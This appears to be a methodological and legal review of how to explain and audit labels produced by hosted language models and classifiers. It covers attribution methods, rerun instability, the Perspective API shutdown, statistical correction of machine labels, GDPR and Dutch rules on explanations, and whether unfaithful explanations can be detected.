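Rule of Thumb starts from a collection of items that the service has already labelled. Instead of asking how the label would change if a feature changed, it asks how much knowing a feature helps someone guess the label. It fits a sum that should give a reasonable guess from any subset *J* of the features:

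$$C(x)\approx F\Big(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Big)$$

*C*(*x*) is the service's output for item *x*, and *G* is the guess made with no information about the item. The number *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the importance of feature *j*'s value, and *F* converts the total to a probability when the output is a label. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides some features at random and adjusts the importances so that the remaining features predict the output as well as possible. For text, it first uses a separate language model to turn each token into a list of numbers, then converts each list to an importance with a single formula.

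One fit covers the whole collection, so further explanations take almost no time. On a set of Indian court judgments, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds on a laptop and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case.

The method can also include facts that were never in the input. Rawal and colleagues tested it on CVs that GPT-4.1-nano had accepted or rejected for an IT job. They added the applicants' race, gender and political orientation as features, and the method gave these features negligible importance.

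The tests on text compare the results with passages that people had marked as important. On film reviews labelled through the GPT-4.1-nano API, Rule of Thumb scored 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random highlighting and 1 for a perfect match. On the court judgments, it scored 0.77 and SHAP scored 0.74. Agreement with human readers measures how plausible an explanation is. Rawal and colleagues say that the legal comparison does not establish which explanations are better.

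The method cannot show what would happen if the text were different. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of abstracts with both "randomised" and "placebo", only "randomised", only "placebo", and neither word. In the version of the method for numerical outputs, the importance of "placebo" is the average output for abstracts that contain the word, minus the average for all abstracts. This is 1 − ¾ = ¼ for the model that outputs 1 when either word is present, and ½ − ¼ = ¼ for the model that outputs 1 only when both are, so the importances don't distinguish the two. The researcher could still tell the models apart by looking up how the service labelled abstracts with only one of the words.

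Like observational SHAP, Rule of Thumb gives two words equal credit if every abstract in the collection contains both or neither, even when the model checks for only one of them. Only a new query with one word deleted could show which word the model checks for.

One of the paper's successes shows the same limit. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They count this in their method's favour because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But the SHAP and LIME scores reflected a change in the model's output when age changed, which someone explaining the model's prediction for one patient may need to know.

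Rule of Thumb has a clearer advantage over the usual workaround of training a copy of the service on its past outputs and explaining the copy. Rawal and colleagues used two such copies to repeat an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. Both copies predicted the rankings with 69% accuracy, but SHAP ranked the features differently for each. Rule of Thumb doesn't require the auditor to choose a copy, though it still depends on the form of its sum and on which items the auditor collected.

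### Why the same text can get two labels

Editing and resubmitting an abstract gives stronger evidence, but only if the service is consistent. A language model computes a raw score *y* for each possible next token and then draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the temperature *T*. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

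If "include" has a probability of 90% and "exclude" 10% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so the model chooses "exclude" about 1.2% of the time. Even at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose the more probable label, its choice may vary. Chips that process many requests at once can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. These differences are most likely to change the label when two labels are nearly tied. If the model reasons before it answers, one different word early on can also change everything it writes afterwards.

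Items near the boundary between two labels are therefore the least stable. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) labelled each piece of a police incident log five times to separate confident labels from borderline ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open models label texts from 14 studies ten times each at temperature 1. Labels changed more often in the more difficult studies, but stability also depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1-8B was among the least stable, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much more stable.

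Current commercial models also vary between runs. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice by the same procedure. It kept 493 records in the first run and 509 in the second, but its decision changed for 94 records (8.3%). Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 passed in only one run.

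*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran 70 prompts five times each. Two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 8.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 9.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3.4% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label, but with a sample this small, up to 4.2% of prompts might still be unstable. The passages quoted as evidence varied more than the labels. Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts and its quotations on 37, so a researcher who asks twice for the evidence behind a label may get different quotations even if the label stays the same.

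Repeated runs can disagree more often when a model does more than label a text. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents simulated financial data and asked for a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra.

Averages like these are weak evidence of how stable a particular item's label is. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked GPT-5 eight questions about a research paper 30 times and reports 92.5% stability. Six questions got the same answer every time. All 18 deviating answers came from the other two, where they made up 30% of answers. The 8.3% disagreement in abstract screening could likewise mean that almost half the records get their less common label in 10% of runs, or that a sixth of them get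 each of two labels half the time, and two runs per record are too few to tell which.

### Telling the effect of an edit from a rerun

Suppose a model marks an abstract "include" in 90% of runs and "exclude" in 10%. Two runs on the unchanged text disagree if the first gives "include" and the second "exclude", or the reverse:

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18$$

Suppose a researcher deletes "placebo" from an abstract, compares many runs of the edited version with runs of the original, and finds that the labels differ 18% of the time. Runs of the original differ from each other just as often, so the result is no evidence that the word mattered. If she runs each version only once, an edit with no effect still has an 18% chance of appearing to change the label.

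A flip rate can also hide an effect. If the model labels the original "include" with probability *p* and the edited version "include" with probability *q*, the two labels differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). When *p* is one half, the flip rate is one half for every value of *q*. An edit that made the model choose "include" every time would then have the same flip rate as an edit that did nothing.

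Comparing the two distributions of labels avoids both problems:

1. Rerun the original text, for example 20 times, in separate requests.
2. Run the edited text the same number of times, alternating with the original so that any change in the service affects both.
3. Compare the share of each label, using a test such as Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

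If the original gets "include" in 18 of 20 runs and the edited version in 15, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 41% of the time. If the edited version gets it in only 9, the probability falls to about 0.6%, which is good evidence that the deletion mattered. Testing 20 phrases this way takes 420 calls, including 20 for the original. With that many tests, a phrase that has no effect could easily pass the usual 5% threshold, so she should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test for any phrase that passes.

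The first step, rerunning the item, sometimes changes what the researcher needs to explain. If the dataset has "exclude" for this abstract and 18 of 20 reruns give "include", the recorded label may have been an outcome that occurs only about 10% of the time. If so, the researcher can explain why the model usually includes the abstract and why "exclude" was possible, but that run differed from the others by chance, not because of anything in the abstract.

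Reruns measure only randomness. An edited abstract may also get a different label because the model reacts to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. On a set of medical questions with altered patient details, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect after this comparison. The test is strict, because a paraphrase written by a language model may accidentally change the meaning and inflate the baseline. To claim that the meaning of "placebo" mattered, a researcher needs to compare the edit with both reruns and paraphrases.

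### What happened to Perspective

All of this assumes that the model that produced the label still exists. The best-documented case where it did not is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Fifty of these used it to measure online discourse, and others used it to filter language models' training data or grade their output.

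Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without providing versions that researchers could cite or return to. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the same text in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that other researchers had scored before September 2020. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%, though the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

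The updates also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models, each when it was added to the ranking. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that the score of one recently published method for making models less toxic had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6% on a measure of worst-case toxicity. They found no announcement that would explain the drop.

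Anyone who deleted words from one of those prompts in 2023 to find out why it had been scored as toxic in 2020 was testing a different model. This is another reason to rerun the unaltered prompt first, since a large change in its score would have revealed the problem. An unchanged score would not have ruled it out, however, because two models can give a text the same score and respond differently to an edit.

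Filters around the model can also limit what it scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult at character 600 could not have affected the score, so even a convincing explanation based on it would be wrong.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody outside the company will be able to test an edited comment. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Combined with the original texts, those scores would be enough for a method like Rule of Thumb, but not for a deletion test.

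Not every service drifts this much. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reran GLM-5 on 598 exam questions after three months, with the same prompt and settings. On 98.5% of the questions, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, though this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A service can still change without notice if its provider can point the same name to a new model. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's moderation service, which researchers call through the alias "omni-moderation-latest".

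When a provider retires a model, its successor is not an equivalent replacement. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) had several models sort text into categories three times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs of the same model ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 between different models. Models from the same family can differ too. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), one group of ratings was very stable with Gemini 2.0 Flash and much less stable with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

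### What to record when the labels are made

Because the model may change or disappear, the researcher has to save what a later explanation will need. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), which tests language models on financial risk review, kept a record of each run with the exact model identifier, the provider's revision, the settings, the limit on output length, the time, any retries, and a fingerprint of the results file that would reveal later changes. For the explanation of one label, the record also needs:

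- the text exactly as the service received it, after any conversion or shortening
- the full prompt, including the examples and any other items in the same request
- the complete response, with any reasons and probabilities
- the threshold or other rule that turned the response into a label

Researchers should take the model's name from the response, if the service reports one, not from the request. *Ask Again* (2026) collected 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Perplexity never reported a model. In 97 sets of repeated Gemini queries, the reported name changed between answers or was missing from some.

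These records let someone see what happened but not test it, so the researcher has to do the reruns and edits while the model is still available, at least for the borderline items and a random sample of the rest. She can also detect updates by resubmitting a fixed set of texts with every new batch, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for public rankings. If the labels for these texts change more between batches than between reruns on a single day, she should treat the batches as labelled by different classifiers.

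An open-weight model removes much of the difficulty, since a researcher can save the weights and run them years later. The settings and computing environment can still affect the labels, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) caution in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*.

### Whether the labels measure the right thing

A faithful explanation describes the model, but a study usually makes claims about something the labels may measure badly, such as political incivility or the quality of trials. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, where 1 would mean the service found every uncivil tweet and flagged no others.

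Testing the measure requires people to label some of the items. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement they need, and to keep the human-labelled items out of the prompts they are developing. They also recommend a test set with similar numbers of each label, so that common labels do not dominate. This helps when one label is rare, but results from such a set do not apply directly to the full collection.

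Suppose a classifier keeps 90% of relevant abstracts and 10% of irrelevant ones. In a test set with 100 of each, 90 of the 100 abstracts it keeps are relevant. In a collection where 5% of abstracts are relevant, it keeps 45 relevant and 95 irrelevant abstracts per thousand, so only 32% of those it keeps are relevant. A researcher can estimate this percentage directly from a random sample of the collection. A balanced sample also works if the researcher knows each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

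A highly accurate classifier can also lead a study to a false conclusion. For example, a study might compare 5,000 articles from each of two newspapers, where 20% of each newspaper's articles are about crime. If the classifier labels the first newspaper's articles perfectly but wrongly marks a further 8% of the second's as crime, it is 96% accurate overall. Yet the measured shares of crime articles are 20% and 28%, and the difference is highly significant on a standard test. Adding more machine-labelled articles makes the false finding look more certain.

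Statistical correction uses the human labels to estimate this error and remove it. Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each machine label *ŷ* with

$$\tilde y_i=\hat y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

Here *y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher chose the item for human labelling. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 articles as crime, and people check a random 500, so π is 0.05. The model marked 150 of the 500 as crime, but 40 of those were false alarms and it missed 10 others, so the human count is 120. Each checked error has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The net correction is −30 × 20 = −600 articles, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%.

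The correction works regardless of how the model makes its mistakes, because the researcher chooses at random which items humans label. For a regression, she uses the corrected values in place of the labels. In this example, 500 human labels alone would also give 24%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The correction reduces that error to about 1.4 points, a modest gain that disappears if the model's labels are poor. The method also assumes that the human labels are right.

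### How the choice of model changes a study's conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 models label the texts with various prompts, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

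Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest for about half. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. In most errors, the machine labels missed a real effect. Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, where a small change in the labels can change whether a result is significant without much changing the estimate, so the 31% includes some fairly mild mistakes. The models are also at least a year old, and better ones would probably lead to fewer errors, but label accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk.

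Baumann and colleagues showed that someone who wanted a particular result could choose among models and prompts to produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and to reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. Part of this risk comes from trying many times, since even 18 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 60% of the time. On average, the style of prompt hardly affected the risk, so careful prompting doesn't solve the problem.

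The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30% to 40% when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. The correction by Egami and colleagues, and a second method of the same kind, reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives should either use a correction and accept more missed effects, or use human labels alone.

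These checks are still uncommon. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended it and that 48 of those did not address validation. They ask researchers to register the model, prompt and settings before seeing any results, and to report every combination they tried.

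## What laws and auditors accept as an explanation

The law does not require an explanation for most research labels, such as an "exclude" label on an abstract. The laws that require explanations apply to decisions about people, like refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or closing a driver's account. This changes if a label helps to decide what happens to someone. For example, a model that screens patient records for a clinical trial can affect who receives a treatment.

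The laws are still useful to a researcher because judges and regulators have had to work out what an explanation must contain and what happens when it is wrong. The bodies that assess research, such as journals and drug regulators, mostly want something different.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation responsible for the processing, called the controller, must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", both at the outset (Articles 13 and 14) and on request (Article 15). None of these articles uses the word "explanation",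 which appears in recital 71, part of the law's introductory text.

The leading judgment on what the law requires of an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

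She would have learned little even from a true statement that the factors were weighted equally. Suppose the company gives her 80 points for her date of birth, 10 for her address and 60 for her sex, then averages them. Her score is 50, below the pass mark of 55. The three factors count equally for every applicant, including those who pass, so she could not learn from the statement that she lost the contract because of her address.

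The Vienna court handling the case appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to supply the scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check what the company told her.

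The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The controller must explain the calculation even if it is complicated. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the company could tell her that an address worth 25 points would have raised her score to 55.

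The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, the company has to explain how it arrived at the one it actually used. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let CK recalculate the score. It preferred an explanation that is easier to read but gives her less to check.

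Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority or court can therefore compare an explanation with the system behind it, but the GDPR does not require this check before the person receives the explanation. CK's case reached that stage because the score she received contradicted the refusal. She would not have had that clue if the explanation had been false but consistent with the refusal.

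An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the Court of Justice did not settle what the company still had to tell her until more than five years later.

### The Dutch draft and opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how organisations should explain automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the authority distinguishes between general and specific explanations. A general explanation describes the process to everybody, usually before any decision is made. A specific explanation, which a person can request, must cover the data used as factors in the decision about them, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to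 reply to a request.

The draft gives "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", followed by a rejection, as an example of what not to write. The authority prefers a sentence saying that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most significant impact. That is much clearer, but which factor has the "most significant impact" depends on the explanation method. Two lenders with the same model could name different factors if one used SHAP and the other used gradients.

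The Dutch data protection authority discusses both factor weights and counterfactuals in its draft guidelines, but warns that organisations may have to supplement them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). PPC Land attributes this warning to a study cited in the draft, which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough to give the person affected control over it.

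The authority places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. In one of its examples, an insightful model prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so ten more square metres add €50,000. Opaque models have many inputs, and their output does not change in proportion to an input or always move in the same direction as the input increases. The authority writes that current techniques do not yet appear to explain these models' automated decisions well enough. Before using such a model, an organisation must work out whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain.

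A law-firm article on Mondaq concludes that the draft "suggests" that lawful automated decisions by an opaque language model "may be practically impossible". This is a reasonable inference, because an organisation that owes an explanation cannot lawfully let the model decide if no technique can supply one. But the draft as PPC Land describes it contains no ban, and Hogan Lovells does not reach the same conclusion. A better technique would also remove the obstacle. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority planned to revise the text before publishing a final version, so organisations cannot treat the draft as settled.

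The restriction applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so organisations can have a person decide instead. Approving whatever the model recommends is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer needs sufficient information and the authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. If the model is opaque, the reviewer can meet that standard by reading the application, without learning what the model's label depended on.

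The authority also rejects self-explanations by language models. If a model answers "3" to "what is the root of 9?" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing the system that produced it. The draft's claim that language models cannot explain themselves, for which it cites a 2024 paper, is too strong, because Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations have predictive value. But they found this only on average, so the authority still has good grounds for not accepting a self-explanation on its own.

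Citing an Amsterdam court, the authority's draft tells organisations to avoid words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" because they are unclear. This advice is hard to reconcile with how language models behave. If a hosted model rejects an application in 18 of 20 identical runs, "the model rejected you because of your income" omits that it sometimes accepts the same application. Reporting those counts would avoid both vague wording and false certainty.

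### What regulators have punished

The same Dutch authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions unlawfully and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has appealed.

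Neither finding required anyone to test an explanation against the model. Showing that a company gave too little information is much easier than showing that the information was false, and may be enough for an authority to impose a fine.

An inspection of 29 Dutch debt collectors found basic failures. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that collectors use algorithms to gather information about debtors, including from social media, and to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. Some decisions were fully automated. The privacy authority wants a person to check every decision with serious consequences and collectors to explain clearly how they use algorithms. The trade association said it could not yet judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

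Explanations can also differ depending on who receives them. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes an online recruitment test that shows the employer more detailed results than the candidate. A candidate can hardly dispute results she cannot see. Comparing her explanation with the model might reveal nothing false, because the problem is what the explanation leaves out.

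The United Kingdom now allows automated decisions on wider grounds than the EU. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), organisations that rely on the new grounds must still provide information about the decisions and a way to contest them, including human review.

### Other duties to explain

Other laws apply more widely than Article 22 but often require less detail. The dates for California and Colorado come from Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

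| Law | Who must explain to whom | What they must explain | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | organisation using a high-risk system, to a person its decision harms | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | discussed below |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | online host, to a user whose post or account it restricts | the reasons, and any role of automation | in force |
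| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | lender, to a refused applicant | the specific principal reasons | in force |
| California privacy regulations | business, to the people its system makes significant decisions about | a notice before use, and further information on request | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | organisation using the system, to a person with an adverse outcome | the technology's role, in plain language, within 30 days | 1 January 2027 |

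These are duties to inform. A comparison with the model would normally come later, if a regulator investigated or a dispute reached a court.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main obligations for those systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so that date alone does not determine when people can start using the right to an explanation. An organisation can satisfy much of the article by describing the system's role, without explaining the model's reasoning. For example, it could tell an applicant that the system ranked the candidates and a manager interviewed the top ten, without saying why the system ranked that applicant eleventh.

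In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from explaining a credit denial only by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

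The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For example, an applicant might have 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If people who only just passed average 35 and 40, her largest shortfall is in income (15 points, against 10 for payment history). If all applicants average 30 and 50, it is in payment history (20 points, against 10 for income). Both answers are accurate, but they would lead her to try to improve different things. A notice with several reasons would probably include both factors, but it would not show which one to work on first.

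California's rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in fields such as employment, housing and health care. Colorado's apply to technology that materially influences a decision, even if a person genuinely reviews it. Colorado also requires developers to give their customers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and to notify them of material updates. Customers could learn from those notices that the model had changed since it made a decision.

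Colorado's law remains valid, but it is uncertain when the state will be able to enforce it. An April 2026 court order bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a forthcoming request to block the law.

The article on Mondaq says such laws generally do not require a perfect technical reconstruction of a decision. If a business cannot fully explain a decision, the article advises it to describe the data it used, the model version, how it validated the model and what human review is available. This is sensible legal advice, and much of the information would be useful to an auditor, but a company could provide all of it without knowing why the model rejected a particular applicant.

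### What journals, ethics boards and research regulators ask for

The auditor of a research label is usually a journal, an ethics board or an agency that receives the study as part of a submission. These auditors mainly require disclosure and evidence about the classifier as a whole.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI tools, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of the work. A researcher who screened 5,000 abstracts can comply by naming the model, giving the prompt and describing her checks, without explaining any individual label.

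The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in January 2025 for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. The amount of evidence it needs depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a mistake would be. In one of the agency's examples, a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening side effect and can go home instead of staying under observation. A wrong "low risk" label could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence of how well the model performs on patients like those in the trial. An explanation of one patient's label might help the company find a fault, but it could not show how often the model is wrong.

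An ethics board normally reviews a study before it begins, when there are no labels to explain. It can ask who will review labels that affect participants, or whether the researchers will keep the records needed to investigate a disputed label.

Focusing on the whole classifier makes sense when a study's conclusion rests on thousands of labels. It is less helpful when a scientist asks why a review excluded their trial. The reviewer can settle whether the exclusion was right by checking the trial against the review's criteria. But a requirement to disclose the model and the prompt does not define what would count as an explanation of why the model excluded the trial, and the scientist may well accept a plausible sentence about study design.

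### What satisfies the reader

People who receive an explanation tend to trust a decision more, even if it goes against them. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

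| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, people's emotional confidence stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, and their intention to appeal stayed above it. The two kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts. A description of how the AI worked lowered it by 0.80 points, although it did not explain the outcome, and an account of the recommendation itself lowered it by 0.93. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, which may be why the content made so little difference.

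This experiment could not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones because participants only imagined the ruling. Eiband and colleagues came closer in 2019, when they gave users of a food recommendation system a real explanation, an empty one with no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference, but the result fits the Dublin finding that people respond to receiving an explanation as well as to what it says.

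It can be a good sign if an explanation leaves people less inclined to appeal. The Dutch authority expects clear explanations to prevent unnecessary objections, because they help people judge whether they have a case. But the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people contest decisions, and complaints often lead someone to examine the system. A false explanation that discourages a complaint is therefore less likely to be discovered.

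An accurate explanation can reveal discrimination. PPC Land recounts a case from the Dutch draft in which an automated system refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A plausible explanation that mentioned only his finances would have given him no reason to suspect discrimination.

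## Whether an auditor can detect an unfaithful explanation

The recipient of an explanation has usually seen neither the model nor the other explanations the provider could have given. How much this matters depends on what the provider stands to gain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, such as a better model. A company developing a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it gains nothing by misleading them. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to give one that is hard to challenge.

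Bordt and colleagues give scientific research as a typical cooperative setting. That fits a researcher who wants to improve her prompt by finding out why a model excluded an abstract. Research becomes adversarial when someone has something to lose from an accurate explanation. This can happen when a scientist complains that a review left out his trial, when a drug company submits machine-labelled evidence to a regulator, or when a journal reviewer suspects that the authors picked the model whose labels gave a significant result. The vendor of a hosted model could also lose customers if an explanation reveals a fault.

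### How much freedom the provider has

Researchers have shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations hide what a model does. Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider rarely needs to, because ordinary technical choices already give it many explanations to choose from. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the classifier itself. On German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features per borrower, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person.

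SHAP values depend on the reference data. Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands of euros, plus 10 if the applicant is a man. A woman who earns €30,000 gets a score of 30. If the lender compares her with other women, who earn €35,000 on average, SHAP assigns −5 to her income and 0 to her sex. If it compares her with all applicants, who earn €40,000 on average and half of whom are men, SHAP assigns −10 to her income and −5 to her sex. Both calculations are correct, but a lender that wants to avoid a complaint will prefer the first.

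Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody has an objective reason to prefer one such explanation to another. Even so, an auditor who knows the reference data can see which comparison the lender made and ask for the other. A regulator could also fix the method, settings and reference data in advance. The regulator's choice would be partly arbitrary, but it would stop lenders from making their own choice after seeing the results.

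The evidence about the choice of classifier is harder to interpret. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations even for a patient on whom they agreed. The models are different, so both explanations may be faithful. A provider could pick the model with the more convenient explanations, but it would then have to use that model. A test on breast-cancer data is more troubling because the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. A recipient could not have told from the explanations whether the model had learned anything.

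Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to ignore the provider's explanations and test the model's decisions. An auditor has to query the model to check an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". For example, an auditor can test whether a lender discriminates by sex by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

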